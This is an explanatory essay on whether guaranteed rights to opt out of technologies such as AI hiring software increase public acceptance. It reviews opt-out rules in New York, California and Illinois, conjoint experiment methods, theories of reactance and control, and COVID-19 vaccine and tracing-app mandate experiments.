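# Do guaranteed opt-outs increase public acceptance of risky technologies like AI?

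## What is a guaranteed opt-out, and what would show that it raises acceptance?

A guaranteed opt-out is an enforceable right to refuse a technology that an organisation applies by default, without losing the service it is part of. Governments and companies often promise one when people oppose a new technology, hoping that those who know they can refuse will stop objecting. The promise has a long history in vaccination, and lawmakers now write versions of it into rules for artificial intelligence (AI).

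In a simple case from hiring, a company uses AI software to score every job application and reject the weakest before anyone reads them. The job posting guarantees a human assessor instead to any applicant who asks, and those who ask compete for the same job as everybody else. Many people could use such an offer. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite surveys of US human resources professionals in which the share of organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. They also cite a 2023 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions.

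Acceptance means being willing to let an organisation deploy a technology, whether or not you use it yourself. Whether an opt-out makes AI hiring software more acceptable therefore depends on the views of other people as well as applicants. For example, a retired teacher who will never apply for another job can still accept or reject AI hiring, and can vote accordingly.

### The opt-out and its neighbours

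Many so-called opt-outs don't meet the definition because nobody can enforce them. New York City's code (American Legal Publishing edition) requires employers to give candidates ten business days' notice of an automated hiring tool and to let them request an alternative selection process. But Wang and colleagues point out that the city's implementing rules don't require employers to provide that alternative, so an applicant may ask for one and not get it. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, lists a yearly bias audit and several notices but no duty to supply a human assessor. A person also has no opt-out if the only way to avoid the software is to give up on the job, since anyone could do that before the employer promised anything.

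California's rules come closer to a guaranteed opt-out. Regulations from CPPA (2026), the state's privacy agency, require businesses to let people opt out of automated technology that makes significant decisions about them. The regulations take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Littler. A business must offer at least two ways to opt out, and may not require people to open an account to do so or retaliate against them. If processing has already begun, the business has 15 business days to stop. It must then wait at least 12 months before asking the person to consent again.

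The same regulations contain wide exceptions. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal a decision after it is made to a human with authority to overturn it. An employer is also exempt if it uses the software solely to assess how well applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An applicant who has only an appeal must be assessed and rejected by the software before a person looks at the file, while an opt-out lets the applicant avoid the software entirely. An opt-out from AI is a human alternative if refusing the AI brings a human decision or service from the start.

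Opt-in rules, exemptions and collective refusal are distinct from these. Under an opt-in rule, an organisation may not apply the technology to a person until that person agrees. Illinois has such a rule for recorded job interviews. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, an employer must notify applicants and explain how the AI works before using it to analyse their videos. The employer must also obtain consent, and may not use AI to evaluate anyone who withholds it, according to the text of the act at LegalFix. An exemption is an opt-out from a legal duty, such as a parent's right to decline a required vaccine. Collective refusal is a decision by a town, region or country to keep the technology out for everyone there, including residents who want it.

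### Why the baseline matters

Whether an opt-out adds to people's freedom depends on the rule it replaces, called the baseline. If an employer has been running every application through AI and now lets applicants ask for a human reviewer instead, the baseline is mandatory AI screening, and the opt-out gives applicants a choice they didn't have before.

If the Illinois legislature replaced the state's consent rule with an identically worded opt-out offer, applicants would lose a protection. The software may not now evaluate an applicant who does nothing, but after the change it would evaluate anyone who missed the notice, misread it or didn't want to look difficult to a prospective employer.

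Another case is a company where people have always read the applications, so the baseline is no deployment. When the company introduces AI with an opt-out, applicants who prefer a human reader must opt out to keep what they used to get by default.

Much of the disagreement over opt-outs comes from people comparing the same offer with different baselines. The company sees the opt-out as a concession because it compares the offer with compulsory use. Its critics compare it with last year, when there was no software, so they see an imposition that people now have to fill in a form to avoid. Both descriptions are accurate. So an experiment that finds people happier with an opt-out than with compulsion doesn't justify replacing consent with an opt-out.

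### Four measures that can move apart

Researchers and officials have at least four ways to measure acceptance, and they often treat one as a stand-in for another.

Stated support for deployment comes closest to the definition of acceptance. Surveys measure it by asking, for example, whether employers should be allowed to use AI to screen applicants. Choosing between versions of a system doesn't by itself show support, because a person can prefer the version with an opt-out and still want neither. Uptake is the share of eligible people who use the technology or do not refuse it. Organised opposition is collective action against the technology, such as petitions, lawsuits, protests and election campaigns.

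Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, stress that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. They also found that the vast majority of survey questions on AI ask about thoughts and beliefs, so few cover feelings or behaviour. In a small example of this gap between views and behaviour, 7.8% of the job seekers whom Wang and colleagues surveyed doubted that employers have the right to make decisions with AI but still intended to apply to employers that do.

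Uptake is the easiest of the four to misread. For example, a hypothetical city uses AI to screen 50,000 job applications a year. Any applicant can ask for a human assessor instead, and 500 do. The mayor's office announces, based on the 99% uptake, that residents have accepted the system.

Suppose, though, that 30% of the 49,500 people who did not refuse think the city should not use the software at all. The uptake figure then includes 14,850 objectors as users. Some never saw the notice, and others feared that asking to opt out would draw attention to them. A campaign against the system has 2,000 members, many of whom have never applied for a city job and so have nothing to opt out of. The next year its membership doubles and it sues the city, but refusals stay at 500 and uptake stays at 99%.

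Uptake can also fall while political opposition eases. If refusals rose to 5,000 and the campaign then disbanded because its members had got what they wanted, uptake would have dropped to 90%.

### Four rival claims

People who promise opt-outs expect them to reassure the public. People may object more to having no say over a technology than to the technology itself. Psychologists use the term reactance for anger at losing a freedom and the drive to regain it. Economists use the term control aversion for being less willing to do something because someone enforces it. If either affects acceptance, support for deployment should be higher among people who learn they can opt out than among similar people who learn that nobody can.

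Offering an opt-out may also make a technology seem more dangerous. An applicant who had never worried about the software may wonder what is wrong with it when offered a human assessor. This is a signal effect, a change in perceived risk that occurs because people take an opt-out offer or a label as information about danger. If it occurs, people who learn of the opt-out should rate the technology as riskier and support it less.

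Opt-outs entrench opposition if the right to refuse makes it more durable or better organised. That right gives refusers a legal status to defend and a reason to find one another. These effects develop over time, so a one-off survey cannot detect them, and the evidence has to come from policies that ran for years.

Opt-outs may also invite free-riding, which is enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its burdens or risks to others. Vaccination is the standard example, since a family that refuses still gains from its neighbours' immunity. A generous opt-out could be popular and still erode the shared benefit, so higher public support would not resolve this problem.

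More than one of these claims can be true of the same policy. An opt-out might reassure most people, and so raise support in polls, while also giving a determined minority something to build a larger campaign around.

### How to read a conjoint experiment

Much of the direct evidence on such questions comes from conjoint experiments, surveys in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. For example, a respondent might see two imaginary hiring systems, each described by features such as how often it wrongly rejects qualified people, who makes the final decision, and whether an applicant can have a human assessor from the start. The respondent picks one system, then sees a new pair.

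Because researchers assign the opt-out at random, systems with and without it are otherwise alike on average. Any difference in how often people choose them is therefore an effect of the opt-out. This difference is called the average marginal component effect, and researchers report it as a change in the probability of choice.

An effect of 0.10 would mean that respondents chose 55% of the systems with an opt-out and 45% of those without. For example, in about 500 of 1,000 pairs, both systems or neither would have the opt-out, so it could not sway the choice between them. In the other 500, only one system would have it, and respondents would choose that system 300 times and the other 200 times. The matched pairs add 250 chosen systems with an opt-out and 250 without, which brings the totals to 550 of the 1,000 systems with an opt-out and 450 of the 1,000 without.

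In general, if h is the share of choices that the opt-out version wins when only one of the two has it, then

effect = (¼ + ½h) − (¼ + ½(1 − h)) = h − ½.

An effect of 0.10 thus means that people choose an option with the feature over one without it about 60% of the time. This follows from a proof in the supplement to Ganter's *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (2021), which also shows that the effect of a feature with k equally likely levels cannot exceed 1 − 1/k. The maximum for a yes-or-no feature is therefore 0.5, and 0.10 is a fifth of that.

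This doesn't mean that 60% of people prefer the opt-out, because the effect averages over how much people care as well as what they want. Suppose four out of ten respondents care so strongly that they always choose the version with the opt-out. The other six would mildly prefer a system without one, perhaps because they expect delays, and when only one version has the opt-out, they choose it 45% of the time. The opt-out version then wins 67% of these contests (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.45), for an effect of 0.17, although most of the ten would rather not have the opt-out. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that the measure can point the opposite way from the majority's preference. Ganter goes further and argues that it is unsuited to describing preferences at all. The measure is still sound for the narrower question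 of how much a feature changes a system's chance of winning.

For the politics of deployment, the larger problem is that respondents have to choose one of the systems. Someone who thinks AI should never screen applicants still has to pick the less bad system, and that choice looks like any other in the data. Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, acknowledge that forced choices do not always resemble the ones people face in politics. When they asked people to rank several options instead, the estimates were much the same but more precise. A ranking would still not show that someone wants no AI at all, unless the options included a process run entirely by people. Asking respondents to rate each system separately also helps, because they can then mark both as unacceptable.

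### Wanting a right is not the same as accepting the technology

Polls showing that people want a right to refuse AI don't show that having this right would make them more accepting of AI. Suppose 80% say that job applicants should be able to demand a human assessor. They will include opponents of AI hiring, who favour anything that limits it, and people who are content with the software and see no harm in letting others avoid it. Neither group has changed its mind about deployment. Dreksler and colleagues found a similar pattern across surveys on AI governance, with general support for regulation but low to middling trust in companies or governments to manage AI well.

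To find out whether a guaranteed opt-out raises acceptance, a researcher has to vary the opt-out and measure acceptance. A random half of respondents read about an AI screener that nobody may refuse, and the other half read about the same screener with a guaranteed human alternative. Both groups then say whether employers may use it. If 40% say yes in the first group and 52% in the second, the opt-out has raised stated support by 12 points over compulsion. If 40% say yes in both groups, it has had no effect, and if only 33% say yes in the second, it has lowered support by 7 points. Any of these results could occur even if 80% of people want the right to opt out.

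## Why might a right to refuse make people more willing, or more wary?

People often put up with dangers they choose, such as skiing, and object to smaller ones they can't avoid. If choice makes the difference, letting people refuse a compulsory technology should increase support for it even if it becomes no safer. Psychologists and economists have proposed several ways this could happen, but there are also reasons to expect an opt-out to alarm people or prolong opposition.

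### Risks people choose

The best-known estimate of how much choice matters comes from *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr assumed that society reaches, through trial, error and correction, an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. On that assumption, accident statistics already show what risks people accept, so nobody needs to ask them. Starr estimated the risk of death and the value of the benefit for several activities, then drew one curve for risks people choose and another for risks they can't avoid. On both curves, risk appeared to rise with the cube of the benefit, but for the same benefit, the chosen risks were about 1,000 times higher.

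Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data. Starr had estimated that accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, and that people accept 1,000 times as much risk from a chosen activity as from an unavoidable one with the same benefit, however large that benefit is. Otway and Cohen used a computer to fit the exponents and got 1.8 for chosen risks and about 6 for unavoidable ones. With these exponents, the two curves cross, and the ratio of chosen to unavoidable risk shrinks by a factor of about 18 each time the benefit doubles. Otway and Cohen concluded that any numerical ratio drawn from these data was speculative, and that there were too few points to justify fitting curves at all.

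Starr's curve for unavoidable risks had only four points. One was natural hazards, which have no benefit to plot, so its position was arbitrary. Another was electric power, which Starr valued at about $1,000 a year for each American. Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100. On a cubic curve, a tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in risk, so using the lower figure would move electricity from the curve for unavoidable risks to the curve for chosen ones.

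In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues put Starr's question to people directly. They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies. Participants said the risk should be lower in half of their judgments, so they had not accepted many of the risks they lived with, contrary to Starr's premise. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online, who said the risk should be lower in only about a quarter of their judgments. These participants also rated motor vehicles and commercial aviation, the other two points on Starr's curve for unavoidable risks, as more voluntary than involuntary.

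The two surveys found different relationships between choice and perceived risk. In 1978, the correlation between voluntariness and perceived risk was close to zero. In the repeat survey, each step towards "involuntary" on a seven-point scale went with about 10 more points of perceived risk, holding eight other characteristics constant. That is a sizeable difference, given that average ratings ran from 17 to 77. But it comes from only 30 activities, and people tended to see the involuntary ones as uncontrollable too, which makes the two characteristics hard to separate. Higher perceived risk also didn't always mean lower acceptance. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item, yet on average they considered the current level of risk roughly acceptable.

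Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, ran a larger version with 382 people and 24 activities, including new concerns such as online fake news. As in the earlier studies, two dimensions summarised the average ratings: how much dread a risk inspires and how unknown it is. Individuals' answers fitted that pattern only modestly.

All of these surveys compare one activity with another. Skiing and nuclear power differ in many ways besides whether people choose them, so the comparison can't show how a right to refuse would affect support for nuclear power or AI hiring software. An opt-out may also leave much of the danger unavoidable, since someone who refuses to ride in driverless cars still has to share the road with them.

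### Anger at losing a choice

Psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance concerns lost freedom rather than danger. He argued that an option becomes more attractive when someone threatens to take it away. In one early experiment, he and his colleagues had students rate several records and told them they could later choose one to keep. When the students returned, some learned that the record they had ranked third was no longer available. Those students tended to rate it more highly than before.

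By the same logic, compulsory AI screening should make a human assessor look more desirable, and an opt-out should remove the cause of the anger. But people feel reactance only over freedoms they think they have. Applicants who are used to human readers lose something when an employer brings in software, unlike applicants who have only ever dealt with software. An opt-out should therefore calm more people when a technology is new than after it has become routine.

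Reactance can also give way when people see a loss of freedom as final. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some participants that lower speed limits were definitely coming and others that they were only likely. People who thought the change was certain viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, while those who thought it might still fail viewed it less favourably. A firm mandate may therefore provoke less anger than its opponents predict, and an opt-out that officials keep threatening to withdraw may provoke more, so it matters whether the right is enforceable. Vaccine researchers have tested reactance more directly by randomly assigning people to compulsory or voluntary policies.

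### Control for its own sake

People may also value controlling a decision even when it brings them no better result. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found a way to measure this. Participants could keep control of a project or hand it to a partner, and each stated the least effort the partner would have to make for it to be worth handing over. At that level of effort, a participant should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

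The economists then turned both options into plain lotteries with the same payoffs and probabilities but no decision attached, and asked each participant what guaranteed sum each lottery was worth. Someone who cared only about money would value the two equally. On average, participants valued the lottery that matched handing over control about 17% more, so they had been willing to take a worse gamble to keep the right to decide.

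Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey applied the question to algorithms in the 2010s, using statistical models much simpler than today's AI. In 2015 they showed that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they tested whether giving people some control would change that. Participants forecast students' scores on a standardised maths test and earned more for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a model they knew was imperfect.

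About a third of participants chose the model when they had to take its forecasts as they were. About three-quarters chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, or overrule a limited number of forecasts. In a second experiment, just under half chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and about seven in ten chose it when they could, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 points. An adjustment of 2 points can hardly improve a forecast. As Wang and colleagues observe, this suggests that people wanted some control, even if it was slight.

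Every participant in these experiments could opt out by ignoring the model and using their own forecasts, so the results, though often cited as evidence for opt-outs, didn't test the effect of adding one. When people had to use the model unchanged or not at all, most in the first experiment chose not to use it. They were more willing to use it when they could influence how it worked for them. An employer applying this lesson might let applicants correct the software's summary of their careers, which is different from letting them avoid the software. The experiments also measured uptake rather than acceptance.

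A later study supports the importance of control but not the idea that people dislike algorithms by default. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) reports three experiments in which 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic decisions. The decision-makers offered different amounts of control and different benefits. Both control and benefits affected which one people accepted, and how much each mattered depended on the kind of decision. Schaap and Bosse also point out that some earlier studies gave participants poorer information about the algorithm's abilities than about the human's, which biased the comparison against the algorithm. If people will give up some control for better results, an opt-out should matter less for a technology that is plainly better than the alternative.

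### Fair treatment, exit and voice

Research on procedural justice, the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, offers another reason why an opt-out might help. Wang and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why people want a fair procedure. One is that it catches mistakes, and the other is that it shows the decision-maker respects them. A 1990 experiment by Allan Lind and colleagues supports the second. People who could comment on a work goal only after the experimenter had set it, too late to change anything, still judged the process fairer than people who couldn't comment at all.

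If applicants want an opt-out only as protection against mistakes, they should value it less as the software improves, whereas applicants who want it as a sign of respect should value it just as much. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with job seekers, participants valued the opt-out about as much when the software wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30%. This is evidence against the idea that they wanted it only as protection against mistakes. It doesn't prove that respect is the reason, since nobody told them how often the human assessor would be wrong.

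However, an opt-out is a limited form of participation. Karlin, in *Public Acceptance of Smart Meters*, cites research showing that people are much more likely to accept a decision if they feel involved in it. Karlin suggests involving electricity customers through opt-in and opt-out programmes, public comments, votes and community events. A vote can stop an electricity company from installing the meters, while a customer who opts out decides about only one meter, and the company learns little about the customer's reasons.

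In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of responding to an organisation. Exit means leaving, and voice means staying and trying to change things through complaint or protest. Wang and colleagues note that an opt-out is a form of exit and an appeal is a form of voice.

Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education, and who would have fought hardest to improve it, are often the first to move their children to private schools. After they leave, the school faces less pressure to improve, and the remaining families are worse off. An opt-out could weaken a campaign against AI hiring in the same way. If the ten applicants who write most of the complaints get human assessors, the complaints may stop while the software goes on screening everyone else.

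An opt-out stops people from protesting only if it gives them what they want. It may satisfy an applicant who wants a personal hearing, but it does nothing for someone who thinks AI hiring is unjust to all applicants or expects it to put recruiters out of work. Opt-outs should therefore lead people with personal grievances to leave a protest first, while those who object on principle remain.

### When an offer looks like a warning

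The signal effect rests on the sensible idea that organisations know more about their technology than the public does. People who can't inspect an AI screener may therefore look for clues in how the employer behaves.

Suppose applicants think there is a 10% chance that a company's screener is seriously flawed. They also believe that 80% of employers with a flawed screener would offer an opt-out, to protect themselves from complaints, compared with 40% of employers with a sound one. Once the company makes the offer, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a flaw at

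(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%.

The offer has nearly doubled the perceived risk. But applicants might equally see it as a sign of confidence, like a money-back guarantee. If they expect 40% of employers with a flawed screener to offer an opt-out and 80% of those with a sound one, the same calculation puts the risk of a flawed screener at about 5%, half the original estimate. If the law requires every employer to make the offer, it reveals nothing about any one employer, and the estimate stays at 10%. Applicants may still wonder why lawmakers thought the requirement necessary and take the law itself as a warning.

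The theory therefore doesn't settle whether an opt-out alarms or reassures people, but it suggests the effect should be strongest when a company offers the opt-out voluntarily and people know little else about the technology. People often do know little. Karlin cites a survey of 1,678 US consumers in which more than half had never heard of a smart meter. For them, a letter explaining how to refuse one might be the first they hear of it. Food labels raise the same worry, though researchers in Vermont found that opposition to genetically modified food fell after the state made labels mandatory.

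### A right for opponents to defend

A right to refuse can also entrench opposition, which is the opposite of Hirschman's draining effect. Once people who object to a technology for different reasons have all registered as refusers, they can explain the procedure to newcomers, and advocacy groups know whom to contact. Political scientists call it policy feedback when a policy changes the politics that later decide its fate. Pensions, for example, helped turn older people into an organised voting bloc that defends pensions.

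Reactance would add to this. Before a company offers an opt-out, applicants may not particularly expect a human assessor. After five years of the offer, they think of that choice as theirs. If the company then withdraws it, perhaps because too many people are free-riding on those who accept the technology, it takes away a freedom it created. The protest could be larger than if the company had never made the offer.

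In 1993, Hirschman concluded that exit and voice had reinforced each other in East Germany in 1989, when a wave of departures helped set off mass demonstrations among those who stayed. He had long thought that emigration to West Germany weakened dissent, because the people most likely to protest kept leaving. People who opt out of a technology are better placed than emigrants to keep protesting, because they remain customers, patients or voters.

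It is hard to prove that a right to refuse entrenches opposition, because governments tend to grant the right where opposition is already strong. A place with an opt-out may therefore have more protest than its neighbours for reasons that predate the right. More convincing evidence would be opposition that grows after the right takes effect, compared with similar places that didn't grant it, or protest that rises sharply when officials try to narrow it.

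The table compares an opt-out with compulsion. Nobody can formally refuse under compulsion, so the uptake column shows how each mechanism affects how many people stay once they are free to leave.

| Mechanism | Support for deployment | Uptake | Protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary risk | Rises among people who can now avoid the danger | High if people think the benefit is worth the risk | Falls, except among people still exposed |
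| Reactance | Rises most where people remember having a choice | Rises, as fewer people refuse out of defiance | Falls, unless the right looks insecure |
| Value of control | Rises, even among people who never refuse | Stays high | Falls a little |
| Procedural justice | Rises, even if the technology makes few mistakes | Stays high | Falls less if people have no say over deployment |
| Signal effect | Falls if the offer looks like a warning, rises if it looks like confidence | Moves with support | Moves against support |
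| Exit draining protest | Little change | Falls as people with personal grievances leave | Falls |
| Entrenchment | Little change at first | Falls slowly as refusers recruit others | Lasts longer and flares up if officials threaten the right |

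## What do experiments comparing voluntary and compulsory measures show?

If people resent losing a choice, they should be less willing to do something when a government requires it than when it is voluntary. Researchers had many chances to test this during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments were deciding whether to require vaccination, masks and tracing apps, which record when phones have been near each other to alert their owners to a possible infection. In Germany, people agreed less with several of these measures when researchers described them as compulsory. In the United States, people said they were more likely to get vaccinated if an employer required it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions.

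### A tracing app with and without compulsion

Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, surveyed 4,799 people in Germany in late April and early May 2020, when stay-at-home orders were in force. The survey covered a tracing app, vaccination, masks, and limits on travel and social contact. Respondents considered each measure once as voluntary and once as enforced.

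Respondents read that the app would use movement and contact data from phones to tell people anonymously about a possible infection, and that it would be more useful the more people used it. Schmelz then asked how far they agreed to use the app themselves, both if the government strongly recommended it but kept it voluntary and if using it was "compulsory and checked by the government". Answers ran from 0 ("not agree at all") to 4 ("fully agree").

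Full agreement with the app fell from 36% when it was voluntary to 18% when it was compulsory, while the share who did not agree at all rose from 22% to 41%. Comparing each person's two answers, Schmelz found that 40% agreed less under compulsion, 12% agreed more, and the rest gave the same answer. Compulsion also lowered average agreement with vaccination and contact limits. It did not change average agreement with masks or travel limits, because about as many people preferred enforcement as disliked it.

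Control aversion therefore varied with the measure, and also between people. Those who distrusted the government objected more to compulsion on all five measures. So did those who believed that most people can be trusted, perhaps because they saw enforcement as unnecessary or insulting. Older people from the former East Germany, who had lived with compulsory vaccination and constant surveillance, objected less than older West Germans to compulsion on every measure except masks.

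Schmelz asked whether people agreed to use the app, not whether they would obey an order to use it, because someone can resent a rule and still follow it. The 41% who did not agree at all therefore does not predict how many would have broken the law. The answers about voluntary use did match later behaviour. Germany launched a voluntary app in June 2020, and within six weeks downloads equalled about 37% of the phones that could run it.

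### Opposition to force and opposition to vaccines

Schmelz and the economist Samuel Bowles then followed some of the same people through the pandemic. Their 2021 paper, *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, reports on 2,653 Germans who answered in both spring and autumn 2020. Full agreement to get vaccinated under a mandate fell from 44% to 28%, although daily infections had risen 15-fold. Agreement to get vaccinated voluntarily stayed at about two-thirds. People had turned against the government forcing them to take the vaccine, not against the vaccine itself, which did not yet exist.

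Loss of trust explains part of the fall in support for enforced vaccination. People who lost trust in public institutions between the two surveys were more likely to withdraw their support. Because Schmelz and Bowles compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones, lifelong differences in character or upbringing can't account for this pattern. But average trust stayed high, so a general loss of trust can't explain the overall fall.

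The two economists also built a model in which compulsion has a drawback even if everyone obeys. People are more likely to want a vaccine after others have taken it, but a neighbour's vaccination is better evidence that the vaccine is safe if it was voluntary.

For example, suppose that under a voluntary policy the share of people who want the vaccine is 30% plus 0.6 times the share already vaccinated. The first 30% get vaccinated, which raises the share who want it to 48%, then to 59%, until it levels off at 75%. Under a mandate, suppose the share is 25% plus 0.5 times the share already vaccinated. Willing vaccination then levels off at 50%, and the government has to compel everyone else. The German surveys support the claim that fewer people want the vaccine under a mandate, but they didn't test the assumption that neighbours who had no choice have less influence.

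*Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022) reports on 2,018 people who answered all three rounds of the survey, the third of which took place in May 2021. Only 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination in every round, while 16.5% opposed mandated vaccination in every round. Three-quarters of that 16.5% had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one round.

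Schmelz and Bowles infer that an early vaccine mandate could have hardened opposition that would otherwise have faded. That worry is reasonable, but their panel members were reacting to an imagined mandate. Their steady dislike of compulsion doesn't prove that a real mandate would have turned willing people into lasting opponents. Timing would also have mattered. By late July 2021, when 73% of German adults had received at least one dose, the survey answers implied that a mandate would have won over almost as many undecided people as it alienated.

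### Anger that spills over

Compulsion might also make people refuse things that remain voluntary. Betsch and Böhm (2016), in *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination*, tested this with an online game in which 297 participants made two vaccination decisions, with incentives that depended on how they played. The first vaccination was compulsory for 144 participants and voluntary for the other 153, while the second was voluntary for everyone. Compulsion made participants with negative attitudes to vaccination angrier and reduced their uptake of the second vaccine by 39%.

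*Vaccination policy reactance* describes a similar pattern with real diseases. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) combined surveys and experiments with 4,629 people in Germany and the United States. In their German surveys, the share of people who wanted COVID-19 vaccination to be mandatory for everyone fell from 73% in April 2020 to 41% by late October.

In one experiment, 993 Germans imagined that COVID-19 vaccination was either compulsory or voluntary. They rated how frustrated, annoyed and disturbed the policy made them feel, and how much it restricted their freedom. These ratings of reactance averaged 3.44 under the mandate and 2.54 under the voluntary policy, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants then said whether they would get a flu vaccine, which was voluntary for all of them.

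The average combines opposite reactions from people who disliked mandates and people who favoured them. Sprengholz and colleagues estimated that among those who disliked mandates, compulsion raised reactance by about 4.3 points without an explanation of why high vaccination rates mattered, and by about 3.5 points with one. Among those who favoured mandates, reactance was higher under the voluntary policy. They seem to have resented others being free to refuse. An opt-out could provoke the same resentment, so it may win over some opponents of a technology but lose some supporters.

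Angrier participants were less willing to get the flu vaccine. This implied a drop in willingness of 0.85 points on a seven-point scale for people who disliked mandates and heard no explanation, and a small rise for supporters of mandates. These estimates are less certain than the effect on anger itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the policy but not the anger, and people who anger easily may also be less keen on flu vaccines for other reasons.

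Another experiment shows that such an effect may not appear in the average result. The Communication Initiative's *Herd Immunity Communication Counters Detrimental Effects of Selective Vaccination Mandates* describes how researchers at the University of Erfurt presented 576 Americans with two fictitious diseases. Some participants learned that the government had made the first vaccine mandatory and that their doctor would give it to them at the next check-up. Overall, they were just as willing as the others to take a second, voluntary vaccine. But compulsion made people angrier if they hadn't been told about herd immunity, the protection that widespread vaccination gives to those who aren't immune. Angrier people were again less willing to take the second vaccine.

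Resentment may also outlast the policy that caused it. *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent* (2026) reports that parents in Kazakhstan became less willing to vaccinate after reading endorsements from public authorities. The researchers link this to memories of pressure during the pandemic, and one interviewee complained of government coercion. But the experiment did not vary past experience of coercion, so it did not test this explanation directly. The effect also disappeared in the full sample of 3,124, which included people without children.

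### Requirements that raised intentions

*Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (Albarracin, Jung and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion from one survey and three experiments in the United States. In the survey, 86% of 299 respondents said they would get a COVID-19 vaccine if they needed it for work, travel or school, but only 68% said they would want it that day if they could have it for free. The two questions differ in more than compulsion, because the first was about what people would do at some point and the second was about what they wanted that day.

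In the experiments, participants imagined that an employer either required vaccination against a new disease or preferred it but left the decision to them. They then rated how likely they were to get vaccinated, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 5 ("extremely likely"). In an experiment with 359 people who considered both situations, the average was 3.90 with the requirement and 3.72 without it. In the largest experiment, 606 people chosen to resemble the US population each considered only one situation, and the average was 3.59 with the requirement and 3.36 without it.

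The same experiment measured how prone people were to reactance in general. Even the more reactance-prone participants gave higher ratings when the employer required vaccination (3.48 against 3.26). A further experiment, with 357 people, was designed to make a backlash more likely by telling participants that only 30% of their colleagues had got vaccinated. Reactance-prone participants still responded positively to the requirement.

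These effects are small, about a quarter of a point or less on a five-point scale. The requirement also seems to have caused some resentment. In the largest experiment, reactance-prone people were more likely to comply under the requirement but felt less obliged to get vaccinated, averaging 2.98 compared with 3.29 when the choice was theirs.

### Why the experiments disagree

The clearest reason the results differ is that the American researchers measured whether people expected to get vaccinated, while Schmelz measured whether they agreed to it. A nurse whose hospital plans to fire unvaccinated staff might be "extremely likely" to get vaccinated and still answer "not agree at all" to Schmelz's question. The American researchers would record a success for compulsion, and Schmelz would record strong opposition. The nurse's resentment matters for the politics of a technology, as does the vaccination,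 because someone who complies can still join a protest or vote against the government.

Schmelz asked respondents whether they would agree to use the app themselves, not whether the government should be allowed to introduce it, so the answers aren't a pure measure of acceptance either. Sprengholz and colleagues came closer to measuring acceptance by asking whether vaccination should be mandatory for everyone.

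Another difference is that Albarracin and colleagues asked about the vaccine that the employer required, while Betsch and Böhm measured uptake of a different vaccine that remained voluntary. Compulsion could raise acceptance of the required vaccine and lower uptake of the voluntary one in the same population.

The subgroups differ in a similar way. A reactance-prone person dislikes taking orders in general but might think a vaccine mandate is sensible. The strongest reactions in the German experiment came from people who specifically opposed mandates. An average can easily conceal these reactions. If a mandate raises the intentions of 70% of people by 0.4 points and lowers those of the other 30% by 0.6 points, the average still rises by 0.1 (0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6).

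National differences probably contribute, since Schmelz found that even two halves of one country reacted differently. But nationality can't be the whole explanation, because *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* reports that Germans found harsh, compulsory tracking nearly as acceptable as voluntary versions that protected privacy. How the options were presented may matter more. Schmelz's respondents compared a voluntary app directly with a compulsory one, which draws attention to the loss of choice. People who see only one policy, as citizens usually do, may judge it mainly by whether they think it will work.

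People's responses to actual vaccination requirements from governments and employers give little support to fears of a general backlash. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a review by Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung (2023), found that mandates and vaccination passports usually raised uptake across whole populations. Jung had also worked on the American experiments. The review identified only one study of mandates that measured actual vaccination, and it found higher uptake among US health workers with an employer mandate than among those without one. The evidence on passports was broader. After Canadian provinces announced that people would need proof of vaccination for many public places, first doses rose by about 66%. Results for Germany conflicted, with one study finding that passports raised uptake there and another finding no significant effect in Germany or Denmark.

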